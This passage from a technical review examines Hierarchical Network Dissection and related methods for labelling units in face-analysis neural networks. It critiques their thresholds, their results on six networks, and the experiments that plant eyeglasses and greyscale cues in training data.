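|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | female | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | male | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | female | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| D | male | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| E | female | 6 | 5 | 30 |

The women's products add up to 44 and the men's to 26, but there are more women, so the sums have to be divided by 3 and 2. This gives scores of 14.67 and 13, and shares of 0.53 for "female" and 0.47 for "male". The threshold for a property with two subgroups is 0.55, so the unit gets neither label.

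The plain average activation in this example is 4 for both groups. The share for "female" is higher only because the strongest response is to a picture of a woman, and multiplying by rank gives strong responses extra weight. If picture E had an activation of 8 instead of 6, the share for "female" would rise to 0.58, enough for the label. Without the ranks it would be 0.54, which is not enough. In a real test with many pictures, a single face matters much less, but strong responses still get extra weight.

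$P_s$ is a share of the total score, although Teotia and colleagues call it a probability. A value of 0.55 for "female" does not mean that a face which activates the unit has a 55% chance of being a woman's. The share also doesn't measure the unit's absolute strength, since making every activation a thousand times smaller would leave all the shares unchanged.

### How much a share of 0.55 requires

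With two subgroups, a share of 0.55 means that one group's average score is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, times the other's. For properties with more subgroups the threshold is 0.30. With four subgroups of equal standing each would have 0.25, and one of them reaches 0.30 when its score is 1.29 times the average of the other three. (With three subgroups, a threshold of 0.30 would have no effect, since at least one share is always a third or more.)

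Because of the ranks, the difference in actual responses can be smaller still. Suppose the two groups are equally large. If a unit's peak activation is nearly the same for all pictures, so that the ranks decide the outcome, a share of 0.55 means that a random picture of a woman activates the unit more than a random picture of a man 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference. If each group's peaks are instead spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the women's maximum needs to be only 11% higher than the men's to give a share of 0.55, and the picture of a woman then gives the stronger response only 55% of the time.

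A preference this small can still be real. When ranks decide and each group has a hundred pictures, a unit with no preference would reach 60% in one direction or the other about once in seventy trials. With a thousand pictures in each group, it would almost never do so. The threshold can therefore pick out real differences, but a unit that only just passes would be nearly useless for telling whether a particular face belongs to a woman. Teotia and colleagues call such units "biased" towards a subgroup, which fits the measurement better than "detector" would.

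Relative to chance, the global thresholds are far more lenient than the IoU cut-off of 0.04, which Freiesleben already considers low. If a concept covers 1% of the picture and a unit fires at random on 0.5% of the picture, the expected IoU is about 0.003. A score of 0.04 is therefore about twelve times the chance level, while a share of 0.55 is only 1.1 times its chance level of 0.5.

This also weakens the case for analysing single units. Rotating a layer of a scene classifier destroyed most of its object detectors. But in a network trained to tell men from women, the two groups differ along many directions by the later layers, so many random mixtures of units would probably be biased towards one gender by a factor of 1.22. A count of gender-biased units then shows that the layer contains information about gender, but not that training has concentrated it in single units.

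A leaning also doesn't identify what the unit responds to. A unit for lipstick will respond more to women's faces, and a unit for grey hair more to old people's. *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2018) relied on such relations to explain a network trained on CelebA's forty attributes. It accounted for the network's score on one attribute by a weighted combination of the other 39. It chose to explain "attractive", "heavy makeup", "male" and "young", on the grounds that local concepts can usually describe global ones but not the other way round.

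The relations are loose, though. John and colleagues point out that wrinkles may not map directly onto age, and that a man's smile may differ from a woman's because their faces are built differently. A unit biased towards "old" might respond to wrinkles, grey hair, the shape of the jaw, or how photographers tend to shoot older people, and Stage I gives all of these the same label. The local stages can narrow this down only if the unit also has a local label.

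### Stages II and III: local concepts

For local concepts, Teotia and colleagues start from the original IoU. In Stage II, they compute each unit's IoU with these concepts and use the best-scoring one only to choose a region. For example, a unit whose best match is "5 o'clock shadow" goes to the cheek region, and all the other concepts in that region become candidates for further labels.

Using IoU to choose a region is sensible, because IoU is good at locating a unit's response but poor at separating concepts in the same location. If three mouth concepts have IoUs of 0.198, 0.200 and 0.201, their order doesn't matter, because all three lead to the mouth. The choice is less secure for a unit that responds to two regions. A broad smile stretches the mouth and lifts the cheeks, but Hierarchical Network Dissection must assign a unit that responds to both changes to a single region. It can give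 a unit several local labels, but only from that region, so a unit that responded to both eyeglasses and beards would lose one of those labels.

Stage III ranks the candidates. Teotia and colleagues take all pictures with at least one concept from the chosen region and calculate a concept score for each concept in the same way as in Stage I. One picture can now count several times. A clean-shaven face with rosy cheeks adds its product of rank and activation to both "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", and concepts that share many pictures end up with similar scores. To pull them apart, Teotia and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its IoU before they convert the scores into shares. In a region with *K* concepts, a unit gets the label *k* if

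$$P_k = \frac{CS_k \cdot \mathrm{IoU}_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} CS_j \cdot \mathrm{IoU}_j} > \frac{1.5}{K}$$

A unit can thus get a concept's label through a strong response, a good overlap, or some of each. If two concepts occur in the same pictures and have the same mask, their response and overlap factors are equal, and so are their shares, so the unit gets both labels or neither. This is reasonable because the concepts can't be told apart from those pictures.

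To pass the threshold, a concept needs one and a half times the average share, which is harder to reach in regions with few concepts. With eight concepts, the top one must score 1.6 times the average of the others. With three it must score twice their average, and with two it must score three times as much as the other. A region with few concepts in the dictionary will therefore tend to yield fewer labels, even if units respond to it as they do to other regions.

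Multiplying by IoU spreads the local shares further apart than the global ones. When Teotia and colleagues plotted the average ratios for each facial region across their networks, many were near 1.5. They set the threshold there so that a unit could have more than one label. But because many ratios are close to the threshold, a small change to it or to the scores is likely to add or remove many labels.

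### Unit 142 of the gender network

The paper's main example is Unit 142 in the second-to-last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify apparent gender. Its highest IoU is 0.1914, with "5 o'clock shadow", and Teotia and colleagues say the unit localises the area very well. Ten ResNet units shown on Bau and colleagues' website have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293, but the comparison is only rough because a cheek fills more of a face crop than most objects fill of a street scene.

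Under the original method the unit's label would be "5 o'clock shadow" and nothing else. Stage III reverses the order:

| Concept | IoU | Share in the cheek region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 o'clock shadow | 0.1914 | 0.1884 |
| Rosy cheeks | 0.1109 | 0.2276 |

Whether "rosy cheeks" and "5 o'clock shadow" both count as labels depends on *K*, the number of concepts in the region. The paper's figure puts eight in the cheek region: left cheek, right cheek, high cheekbones, rosy cheeks, 5 o'clock shadow, no beard, bags under the eyes, and action unit 6, which raises the cheeks. The threshold is therefore 1.5/8, or 0.1875. Both concepts pass, "rosy cheeks" comfortably and "5 o'clock shadow" by 0.0009.

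The unit would lose its second label, "5 o'clock shadow", if the dictionary left out a concept that the unit hardly responds to. The six concepts other than the two labels share the remaining 0.584, so the weakest of them has at most 0.097. Without that concept, the share of "5 o'clock shadow" would rise to no more than 0.209, below the threshold of 0.214 for seven concepts. "Rosy cheeks" would still pass.

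A reader can also undo the multiplication by IoU using the published figures. Rosy cheeks has 1.21 times the share of 5 o'clock shadow (0.2276 against 0.1884) but 0.58 times the IoU (0.1109 against 0.1914). Dividing 1.21 by 0.58 gives 2.1, so before the adjustment for overlap, pictures labelled "rosy cheeks" had an average score about twice as high as pictures labelled "5 o'clock shadow". If the unadjusted scores of these two concepts were compared only with each other, their shares would be 0.68 and 0.32, a much wider gap than the 0.55 and 0.45 that make a unit gender-biased in Stage I.

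Teotia and colleagues take the example to show that a unit can correspond to more than one concept and that choosing by IoU alone hides some of them. The second point is well supported, but the first is less certain because the two concepts tend to apply to different people. Stubble grows mostly on men, and Teotia and colleagues note that "rosy cheeks" is mostly a label for women's faces. In a network that separates men from women, the two concepts are evidence for opposite answers, so it would be odd for the network to learn a unit that responds to both as separate features. A simpler reading is that Unit 142 responds to the skin of the cheeks, and responds more strongly when that skin is smooth or reddish. It would then fire in about the right place on a man with stubble, which would explain the high IoU, but more weakly than on a woman with rosy cheeks.

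If so, the original label was misleading as well as incomplete, since someone who read "5 o'clock shadow" in a gender classifier would guess that the unit counts towards "male". The unit's shares for "no beard" and for the plain cheeks would help to decide whether this is the case, and up to three more concepts could pass the threshold within the remaining 0.584. A more direct test would be to add or remove stubble and redness separately in photographs of the same faces and see which edit changes the unit's activation.

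## What dissection found in six face networks

Teotia and colleagues ran Hierarchical Network Dissection on six networks, two trained for face recognition and one for each of four other tasks. They trained four of the networks themselves and used pretrained versions of the beauty network and FaceNet. This FaceNet is a public version of Google's system, trained on a smaller dataset called VGGFace2. In each network, they labelled the units of one convolutional layer near the output.

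| Network | Training pictures | Architecture | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | IMDB-WIKI, about 500,000 celebrity pictures | ResNet-50 | average error of 6.64 years |
| Apparent gender | IMDB-WIKI | ResNet-50 | 90.8% correct |
| Beauty | SCUT-FBP5500, 5,500 faces rated from 1 to 5 | ResNet-18 | mean squared error of 0.137 |
| Smile | 6,000 pictures from CelebA | ResNet-50 | 91.2% correct |
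| FaceNet | VGGFace2, millions of pictures | Inception-ResNet-V1 | 99.6% correct on Labeled Faces in the Wild |
| FairFace recogniser | FairFace, about 100,000 pictures | ResNet-50 | 86.8% correct in validation |

The age and gender networks have the same architecture and training pictures and were dissected at the same layer, so differences between them should come mostly from the task. The two recognisers differ in architecture and training data, and it isn't clear that they learned the same task.

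### What the FairFace network learned to recognise

Training a recogniser on triplets, as Schroff and colleagues did, requires knowing which pictures show the same person. Teotia and colleagues generated 80,000 triplets per training pass from FairFace but do not explain how they decided which pictures showed the same person. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) describe labels for race, gender and age group, but none for identity. They began with faces sampled at random from a huge Flickr archive, so most people probably appear only once. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also lists FairFace's task as classifying race, gender and age.

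If Teotia and colleagues matched pictures by demographic group, the network learned to sort people into groups. If they used two altered copies of one photograph as a matching pair, it learned to ignore the alterations. Either method could produce a validation accuracy of 86.8%, but neither would teach the network to recognise faces the way FaceNet does.

For each whole-face property, such as skin tone, the FairFace network's units were strongly biased towards individual subgroups, whereas FaceNet had many biased units for all four properties. Teotia and colleagues took the FairFace pattern as a sign that the network generalises poorly, but it would also be expected if group labels had defined the matching pairs.

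### Which regions and concepts the units matched

In every network except the beauty network, more units matched concepts in the cheek region than in any other. Few units matched concepts in the nose region. Teotia and colleagues attribute this to the IoU scores, which in their results favoured concepts covering a large area under both their method and the original one.

Coarse activation maps probably contribute. A ResNet-50 shrinks its input 32-fold by its last stage, so an image of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid. Each grid position covers about 2% of the image, and a response to a small feature tends to spread beyond that feature. Suppose a unit's mask covers 4% of the image. If the nose covers 2%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5. If the cheeks cover 6%, a mask anywhere inside them scores 0.67. At these sizes the cheeks score higher and allow more error in placement,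 though the advantage disappears for regions much larger than the mask.

The Face Dictionary also has eight concepts for the cheek region, so the region has eight chances to be a unit's best match. The concepts' masks have slightly different outlines or appear in different pictures, so a unit that responds vaguely to the middle of the face has a good chance of matching one. A shortage of nose units therefore doesn't show that face networks ignore noses.

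The kinds of concepts varied more between networks than the regions did. Attributes such as "rosy cheeks" were the most common in the age, gender, smile and FaceNet networks. Action units, which are coded muscle movements, were the most common in the beauty network, and plain face parts were the most common in the FairFace network. FaceNet's units matched the vast majority of the dictionary's local concepts, while the FairFace network's units matched only a few, most of which cover a large area.

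FaceNet's result fits the expectation that a recogniser needs units for variants of a part more than for the part itself. The FairFace result goes against it, possibly because the expectation is wrong, because 100,000 pictures were too few for the network to learn finer distinctions, or because the network never had to tell individuals apart.

In the age network, most units leaned towards particular age groups, including most of those with a local label. In the gender network, units leaned mainly towards "male" or "female", in roughly equal numbers. Because the two networks were otherwise so similar, this is good evidence that the task affects what units respond to. It is weaker evidence on whether units match concepts, because a layer near the output of a gender classifier has to respond differently to men and women in some way.

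Teotia and colleagues suggest that FaceNet's biases towards certain subgroups may reflect the make-up of its training data. A face recogniser could also develop some of these biases on balanced data, because skin tone and apparent gender help to tell people apart.

For the beauty network, the most common global label was skin tone, and most local labels fell in the eye region. Teotia and colleagues connect these findings with research on the role of facial expressions and skin tone in judgements of attractiveness. The connection is plausible, but the beauty network also had one of the lowest shares of labelled units, so these labels leave out a large part of the layer.

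### The smile network and gender

The smile network gave the least expected result. Most of its units leaned towards one gender, and their local labels were often "no beard" and "rosy cheeks", which apply mostly to women in the dictionary. Teotia and colleagues saw no reason for smiling to depend on gender, so they checked the training pictures and found that women made up 60% of the smiling class. They concluded that the network had probably used this imbalance to learn faster.

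Other researchers also treat smiling as unrelated to gender. *FineFACE* (2024), which tests methods for making face classifiers fairer, follows earlier studies in listing "smiling" among thirteen gender-independent attributes. That classification concerns the word's meaning, and smiling and gender can still be correlated in a particular set of photographs.

Whether the 60/40 split connects them depends on the share of women among the unsmiling faces, which Teotia and colleagues do not report. Suppose half the training pictures show smiles. If the unsmiling half has as many women as men, a network that guesses "smiling" for every woman and "not smiling" for every man is right 55% of the time. If the unsmiling half is 40% women, the guess is right 60% of the time. If it is 60% women, gender gives no information about smiling. This is possible because CelebA as a whole has more pictures of women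 than of men, as Kärkkäinen and Joo note. Even if the guess were right 60% of the time, gender would explain only a small part of the network's 91.2% accuracy.

The lean could also come from the pictures used to test the units. Suppose the dictionary has 100 women and 100 men, of whom 60 women and 40 men are smiling, and a unit has a peak activation of 2 for every smiling face and 1 for every other face. Stage I multiplies each activation by its rank and averages the results, which gives about 201 for the women and 151 for the men. The share for "female" is 201/352, or 0.57, above the threshold of 0.55. A unit that responds only to smiles would thus count as biased towards women, and it could not be labelled "smiling" because the dictionary doesn't include that concept.

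The same doubt applies to the local labels. A smile lifts and rounds the cheeks, and a beard hides part of that change, so the best-matching labels for a unit that responds to smiling cheeks may well be "rosy cheeks" and "no beard".

The dissection led Teotia and colleagues to check their training data, where they found an imbalance. That finding is useful whatever the units respond to. Showing that the network relied on gender would require examining its errors. If the network treats being a woman as evidence of a smile, it should miss more smiles among men and report more false smiles among women. Testing the units on equal numbers of smiling women, smiling men, unsmiling women and unsmiling men would show whether they respond more to one gender or only to smiles.

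### How many units received a label

Teotia and colleagues also measured the share of units that received at least one label in the later layers of each network. For most networks the share was roughly 70–80% with Hierarchical Network Dissection and 50–60% with Network Dissection, which they ran with the local concepts of the same dictionary. FaceNet was an exception because of its unusually rich set of matches. The beauty and FairFace networks had the lowest shares, with very few layers reaching 50%. The 70–80% range therefore describes the age, gender and smile networks.

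They warn that comparing the two methods by coverage is "not strictly fair", because the original cannot assign global concepts. That difference may account for the whole gain. Allowing several labels per unit cannot raise coverage, since a unit with three labels still counts once. The new method's local stages also start from the same IoU scores as the original, so if they use the same cut-off, they can't label any unit that the original would miss. The additional units must then be ones that matched no region of the face but responded more to some age group, gender or other subgroup.

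In a layer of 100 units, going from 55 labelled units to 75 means that 20 of the 45 units without a local match gained a global one. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.30 are lenient enough to make this easy, because each unit is tested on four properties and needs to pass only one. If a unit had a 30% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one global label. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between networks, but coverage of 70–80% does not require most units to respond to anything very specific.

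Allowing several labels per unit raises the number of units counted for each concept, which Teotia and colleagues present as another advantage. With eight concepts in the cheek region, a unit can have up to five local labels, because each needs a share above 0.1875 and the shares add up to 1. A single unit that responds to cheeks can therefore be counted in up to five columns of the chart. Concepts that Network Dissection missed may appear for the same reason. Some may well be real matches that the rule of one label per unit had hidden, but the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these from duplicates.

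Coverage hardly changed between the middle and last layers. Teotia and colleagues infer that the networks already represent facial concepts well at the middle stages. In scene classifiers, by contrast, units for whole objects appear mostly near the end. Face parts and skin textures may be simple enough for middle layers to represent, or coverage may be so easy to achieve that it misses a difference between the layers.

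### Several concepts or several names for one

Teotia and colleagues say that some units get several labels because the concepts lie close together on the face and a unit does not easily distinguish concepts that look almost alike. This is compatible with each unit responding to a single visual property that has several labels in the dictionary.

Units with labels from different parts of the face would be stronger evidence against the idea of one concept per unit, but Stage II cannot find them because it assigns each unit to one region. It can only find combinations within a region, such as the two cheek labels of Unit 142, where a common cause is most likely.

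Combinations of local and global labels are no clearer. A unit that responds just to beardless faces can be labelled both "no beard" and "female". Distinguishing a beard unit from a gender unit requires pictures of enough beardless men and a separate score for those men.

The Face Dictionary may already have enough pictures for some comparisons of this kind. An investigator could compare a unit's responses to stubble and clean-shaven cheeks using only pictures of men, then its responses to rosy and pale cheeks using only pictures of beardless women. If the unit responded more strongly to both stubble and redness, that would support labeling it with both concepts. If it responded more strongly to only one, the other label came from the kind of person who tends to have that attribute. Shared masks would not affect the results, because both comparisons are within one region.

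The study gives stronger evidence against a different part of Network Dissection, its rule of labeling each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. In each of the six networks, Teotia and colleagues show two units for which that concept is not the one with the highest share in Stage III. They chose these units as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens. But they do show that, on a face, the concept with the highest IoU can poorly describe what makes a unit respond strongly, even if the unit responds to only one thing.

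### Tests that the study did not run

The paper reports no dissection of an untrained network or of a layer with a rotated basis, no ablation of labelled units, and no human ratings of the labels. Researchers had used all of these except the untrained network as direct checks on object or scene classifiers. Zhou and colleagues had also examined how the number of training steps and the initial weights affect the results.

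An untrained network would be a particularly useful comparison for faces because random filters still respond to edges and brightness. The crops put eyes in nearly the same place each time, so a unit that responds to strong edges could overlap the eyes in many pictures. A unit whose activation rises with brightness would lean towards lighter skin. Some of the 70–80% coverage would probably remain in an untrained network, but how much is unknown without the test.

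Rotating the basis would address the question about single units more directly. Bau and colleagues ran this test on a scene classifier, and running it on a face network would require no retraining. If most of the local labels disappeared and the global ones stayed, then face networks would have units for beards or cheeks, while gender and age would be properties of the layer as a whole. If both kinds of label remained, we could learn little about individual units from them.

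Teotia and colleagues did not ablate units, so the labels also leave open whether a unit contributes to the network's answers in the way its label suggests, a question Freiesleben raised about scene classifiers. In separate experiments they manipulated the training data, using eyeglasses and greyscale pictures, but this does not test the effect of removing units from a trained network.

### Other dissections of face networks

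Dethy (2018) applied Network Dissection to faces before Teotia and colleagues, who believed that nobody had explored this. In her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Assessing the usefulness of NetworkDissection in identifying the interpretability of facial characterization*, she used the original method on age and gender classifiers, with a hand-labelled dictionary of facial features, skin tones and textures. Every network she tested had units for facial features and units for skin tones.

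Dethy also reports that the method applied labels reliably when she added concepts and samples to the dictionary. This is easier to achieve with IoU than with the shares that Teotia and colleagues used. The IoU between a unit and "nose" does not depend on the other concepts in the dictionary, so a new concept changes the unit's label only if it scores higher. In contrast, a share changes whenever a concept is added to or removed from the region, which is why Unit 142 could lose a label when an unrelated concept was removed. Reliable labels can still be wrong, since a unit would keep the label "nose" through any number of additions if none of them described it better.

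Expression networks have a longer history of such claims. Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, found that the patterns that most excited individual units resembled action units. They then checked the resemblance against labelled muscle movements in one of their data sets. *Facial Expression Recognition Research Based on Deep Learning* (2019) called channel 113 the network's detector for action unit 1, the raising of the inner brow, because a comparison of activations across channels showed the largest separation for that movement there. Some channel must always have the largest separation, so this comparison finds the best candidate but doesn't show that it is a good detector or that it responds only to that movement.

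No one appears to have replicated the six dissections. As of April 2026, Crossref had recorded two works that cite the paper, though it can miss citations. Later research on face recognisers has mostly studied the embedding instead of convolutional units, and has moved from the embedding's individual elements to directions fitted to data. In *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Plesh, Križaj and colleagues looked for such directions partly by blending regions of different faces.

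Other studies use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These studies try to name the directions, called features, instead of the units. Rot and Grm (2024), in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, interpreted features by looking at the pictures that activated them most. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2026), in *FaceMINT*, turned this approach into a software library, but people still do most of the naming by inspection.

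In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the naming. They describe existing work of this kind on biometric systems as limited, and their overview of earlier methods lists Network Dissection under general vision but omits the hierarchical version. They studied four recognisers with embeddings of 512 numbers and gave each an autoencoder with 8,192 features, about 32 of which are active for an average picture.

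To find a feature for "bald", they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture, to select the 1,024 training pictures that fit best and the 1,024 that fit worst. The score of feature *n* for concept *c* is the difference between its rates of activity in the two sets:

$$S_n(c) = r_n^{+}(c) - r_n^{-}(c)$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active in every picture of a bald person and in no others, and 0 if it is active equally often in both groups. Todorov and colleagues took the ten best features and kept those for which at least 80% of the 10,000 most activating pictures, each of a different person, also counted as bald. This is much stricter than requiring a share of 0.55.

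They then tested the label by adding the feature's direction to the embeddings of 100 faces, converting the results back into pictures with a decoder, and having CLIP judge baldness with phrases that they had not used in the search. At the stronger of two settings, the average baldness score rose by 0.28 to 0.53 in the four networks. In a separate test, they took each feature in turn and made a much larger change to one picture's embedding in each same-person pair. The share of these pairs that the recogniser wrongly rejected rose by at most half a percentage point, so no single feature seems to be essential for recognising a person.

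The test shows that the direction carries information about baldness, but it does not rule out other information. Most bald people are men, and the contrasting phrases for "bald" describe thick hair, voluminous hair and a hair parting, so they don't control for gender. The same feature might also pass the search for "man", and the gain score would not reveal this because it measures only the concept the investigator asked about. Todorov and colleagues also start from a concept and search for features that fit it, so their results give no estimate of how many of the 8,192 features have a clear meaning.

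## Training experiments that plant a concept or force filters to be local

If a dissection method labels ten units in a finished network "eyeglasses", researchers don't know how many eyeglasses units there really are, or whether the network uses them. Researchers who also control the training know part of the answer in advance. They can design the training images so that a chosen concept helps with the task, then check whether the method finds units for that concept. They can also penalise filters that respond all over the face, and see what changes when the responses become more local. In both cases they know what the training rewarded, but not exactly what the network learned.

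### Eyeglasses in a gender classifier

Teotia and colleagues built six training sets for a gender classifier. In each set, *P*% of the men and (100 − *P*)% of the women wear eyeglasses, with *P* running from 50 to 100 (presumably in steps of ten). At *P* = 50, eyeglasses don't help predict gender. At *P* = 100, every man wears them and no woman does, so a network could classify gender from glasses alone. If a set has equal numbers of men and women, half of the faces have glasses at every value of *P*, and only the link between glasses and gender changes. Teotia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each set and dissected its second-to-last convolutional layer.

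The number of units labelled "eyeglasses" did not rise steadily with *P*. It was about the same in the balanced network and the networks trained at intermediate values, but more than three times as high at *P* = 100. The number of units assigned to the eye region, however, grew as *P* grew, while the number assigned to the cheeks shrank. Teotia and colleagues take this as a hint that units may discriminate between regions of the face but "not so much for individual facial concepts".

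If they are right, the region that Hierarchical Network Dissection gives for a unit is more trustworthy than the concept it gives. For example, at *P* = 90, glasses alone give the right gender for 90% of the training faces, about as often as the ordinary gender classifier in the same study was right. But an auditor who counted eyeglasses units in the network trained on those faces would find nothing unusual. Counting eye-region units would point the auditor to the right part of the face but would not distinguish glasses from mascara or eyebrows.

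The late jump is less strange than it looks, however. With equal numbers of men and women, the information that glasses give about gender, in bits, is

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad p = P/100$$

This comes to 0.03 bits at *P* = 60, 0.28 at 80, 0.53 at 90 and 1 at 100, so nearly half of the total is gained between 90 and 100. Going from 90 to 100 also removes the remaining men without glasses and women with them, so a network no longer needs any feature other than glasses to tell men from women.

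This cannot be the whole explanation, because other measures changed earlier. For each network, Teotia and colleagues collected the fifty pictures of each gender with the highest activation scores. As *P* rose, more of the men in these pictures wore glasses and steadily fewer of the women did. The networks had evidently learned the link between gender and glasses gradually, but the count of eyeglasses units did not reflect this.

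The scoring could produce that failure even if many units responded only to glasses. Suppose the threshold for a label is 0.1875, as in the cheek region, and the "eyeglasses" share in each of thirty units rises from 0.12 to 0.18 as *P* goes from 50 to 90. The count would stay the same even though all thirty units had changed, and a small further rise would add all thirty at once.

The count also misses units that respond to the absence of glasses. If glasses indicate "male", then bare eyes indicate "female", so a unit that fires on uncovered eyelids is as useful as one that fires on frames. The method would probably label that unit as a part of the eye or a movement of the brow, and so count it under the eye region instead of "eyeglasses", even though it detects the planted distinction.

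The drop in the number of cheek units adds little evidence, because Stage II assigns each unit to one region, so an increase in eye units tends to reduce the count for another region.

Diniz and Schwartz (2021) also provide direct evidence that a single unit can indicate whether a person is wearing glasses. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, they looked for the most informative outputs in the hidden layers of networks trained only to identify people, and predicted eyeglasses from a single output with over 96% accuracy. The strength of this result depends on how many people in the test images wore glasses, but it still makes it hard to defend a general rule that units distinguish regions but not concepts.

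The eyeglasses experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, that the number of units labeled with a concept is a poor measure of how much a network has learned about it. To test whether the units respond specifically to glasses, an investigator could add glasses digitally to pictures of the same faces and measure how much each unit's response changes, without applying a threshold. Training several networks for each value of *P* would also help, because the number of matching units can vary with the initial weights, and Teotia and colleagues seem to have trained only one per value.

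### Greyscale pictures in a gender classifier

Teotia and colleagues repeated the design with colour, a property of the whole image. They used greyscale for *P*% of the men's pictures and (100 − *P*)% of the women's. They computed each unit's shares for colour and greyscale on a separate test set, and counted a unit as biased if either share exceeded 0.55, as they had for gender. They measured one layer in each of the network's four blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units, because a network can detect colour in its early layers.

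The number of biased units grew in all four layers between *P* = 50 and *P* = 100. It grew evenly in the third layer, but in the others it fluctuated before rising steeply as *P* approached 100. At *P* = 100, nearly all units in every layer were strongly biased. The global score can therefore reveal a planted bias, but it is less dependable for mild biases, such as the 60/40 gender skew in the smile classifier's training pictures, because fluctuation in three of the four layers could hide the effect of a small difference in *P*.

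The last layer had by far the largest percentage of biased units at every value of *P*. Teotia and colleagues connect this with its closeness to the output, where the planted cue matters most to the network's performance. That cannot explain why the balanced network shows the same pattern, since colour does not predict gender there. An earlier experiment with objects suggests another reason. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort colour pictures into ten kinds of object, with no greyscale pictures. A linear classifier could then use the network's features to tell colour from greyscale pictures with 82% accuracy. Networks apparently separate the two even when training does not reward it, so a count of biased units means little until one subtracts the count for a balanced network.

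Wang and colleagues also checked more directly whether a network relies on a planted cue. They made 95% of the training pictures greyscale for five kinds of object and 5% for the other five. The resulting network was right 89.0% of the time on a test set entirely in colour. A network trained only on greyscale pictures reached 93.0% on the same test, so the first network must have been using colour as a clue to the object. The same test would suit the gender networks, since one that relied on greyscale should misclassify men in colour and women in greyscale more often than men in greyscale and women in colour.

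Greyscale is a very easy test of whether a method can find facial concepts. Wang and colleagues warn that colour and greyscale form two separate classes, that a linear formula converts one into the other, and that a classifier for them is far simpler to build than one for gender. Converting a picture to greyscale affects every pixel of the face but changes nothing else in it, whereas a change in apparent age always comes with other changes to the face. A method that finds greyscale units has shown that it can detect a large difference between two sets of pictures. With faces, it is harder to identify the cause of the difference, which the investigators in this test already knew.

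### Filters trained to stay in one place

In *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) changed the training objective instead of the pictures, so that each element of a recognition network's embedding would represent one part of the face. Their smaller network, based on CASIA-Net, ends in 320 filters that read a stack of activation maps from three depths of the network. Each filter produces a map of 24 by 24 positions, and the average of that map is one element of the embedding. Every element therefore has a corresponding map, unlike in FaceNet.

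They added two penalties to the usual training for identity. The spatial activation diversity loss, which they adapted from a method for matching objects called AnchorNet, discourages filters from resembling one another. One of its terms compares their activation maps. If $\psi_i$ is the map of filter *i*, the term is

$$L_{\text{response}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{\langle \psi_i, \psi_j \rangle}{\|\psi_i\|\,\|\psi_j\|} \right)^2$$

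The fraction is the cosine similarity of two maps. Two filters with identical maps contribute 1 to the sum, and two filters that are never active at the same position contribute 0. The other term does much the same for the filters' weights, where $F_i^p$ stands for the weights of filter *i* at position *p* of its small window:

$$L_{\text{filter}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \left| \sum_p \frac{\langle F_i^p, F_j^p \rangle}{\|F_i^p\|\,\|F_j^p\|} \right|$$

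To make the maps sharply peaked, Yin and colleagues keep only the 24 largest-magnitude values of the 576 in each map and set the rest to zero. When comparing maps, they also blur the remaining values, which pushes the filters further apart.

The other penalty, the feature activation diversity loss, needs pairs of pictures. Yin and colleagues train a Siamese network, that is, two copies of one network with the same weights. One copy receives a face $I$, and the other receives $\hat{I}$, the same face with a patch covered. In the basic version the patch is a black rectangle of 32 by 12 pixels, which they place at random on a template and warp to fit the pose of each face. With $f_i$ for element *i* of the embedding, the penalty is

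$$L_{\text{FAD}} = \sum_i \tau_i \left| f_i(I) - f_i(\hat{I}) \right|$$

The factor $\tau_i$ is 1 for the 260 elements that change least when the patch covers the face, and 0 for the other 60. Training therefore makes most of the embedding less sensitive to any one patch, while the other 60 elements can still change with it. The network must also identify the covered face from the 260 stable elements alone. When Yin and colleagues applied the penalty to all 320 elements, the share of same-person pairs that the network recognised fell from 79.2% to 74.6%.

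They then measured where the filters respond. For 1,000 test pictures they located each filter's strongest response, transferred the location to a standard frontal face, and computed the filter's average location $c_i$, giving more weight to strong responses. The average distance of the *K* filters from their common centre measures how widely they cover the face:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left\| c_i - \bar{c} \right\|, \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

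On pictures 96 pixels wide, this distance was 6.9 in the ordinary network, 17.1 with the spatial loss and 18.7 with both losses. A filter whose peak moves around the picture can also have an average peak position near the middle, so the low figure does not mean that ordinary filters all respond to the middle of the face.

A filter's consistency is measured by the standard deviation of its peak location across pictures. The published version of Yin (2019) gives an average of 25.7 for the ordinary network. For the network trained with the losses, the average was 12.9 for the filters' highest values and 13.4 for their lowest. If these figures are pixels along one axis, peaks placed at random in the picture would have a standard deviation of 27.7, so the ordinary filters had hardly any fixed location. The filters trained with the losses did have one, although the standard deviation of their peaks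 was still more than an eighth of the picture's width.

Covering part of the face confirmed the locations. The elements that changed most were those whose filters were, on average, located near the covered area. Covering the eyes or mouth produced maximum changes of about 0.6, while covering less important areas such as the forehead produced maximum changes of only 0.15.

The network lost little or no accuracy as a result. The table gives results on IJB-A, a test set of faces photographed under uncontrolled conditions. The middle columns show the share of same-person pairs accepted at thresholds that also accept 1% or 0.1% of different-person pairs.

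| Network | Accepted at 1% false matches | Accepted at 0.1% false matches | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-Net | 74.3% | 49.0% | 86.6% |
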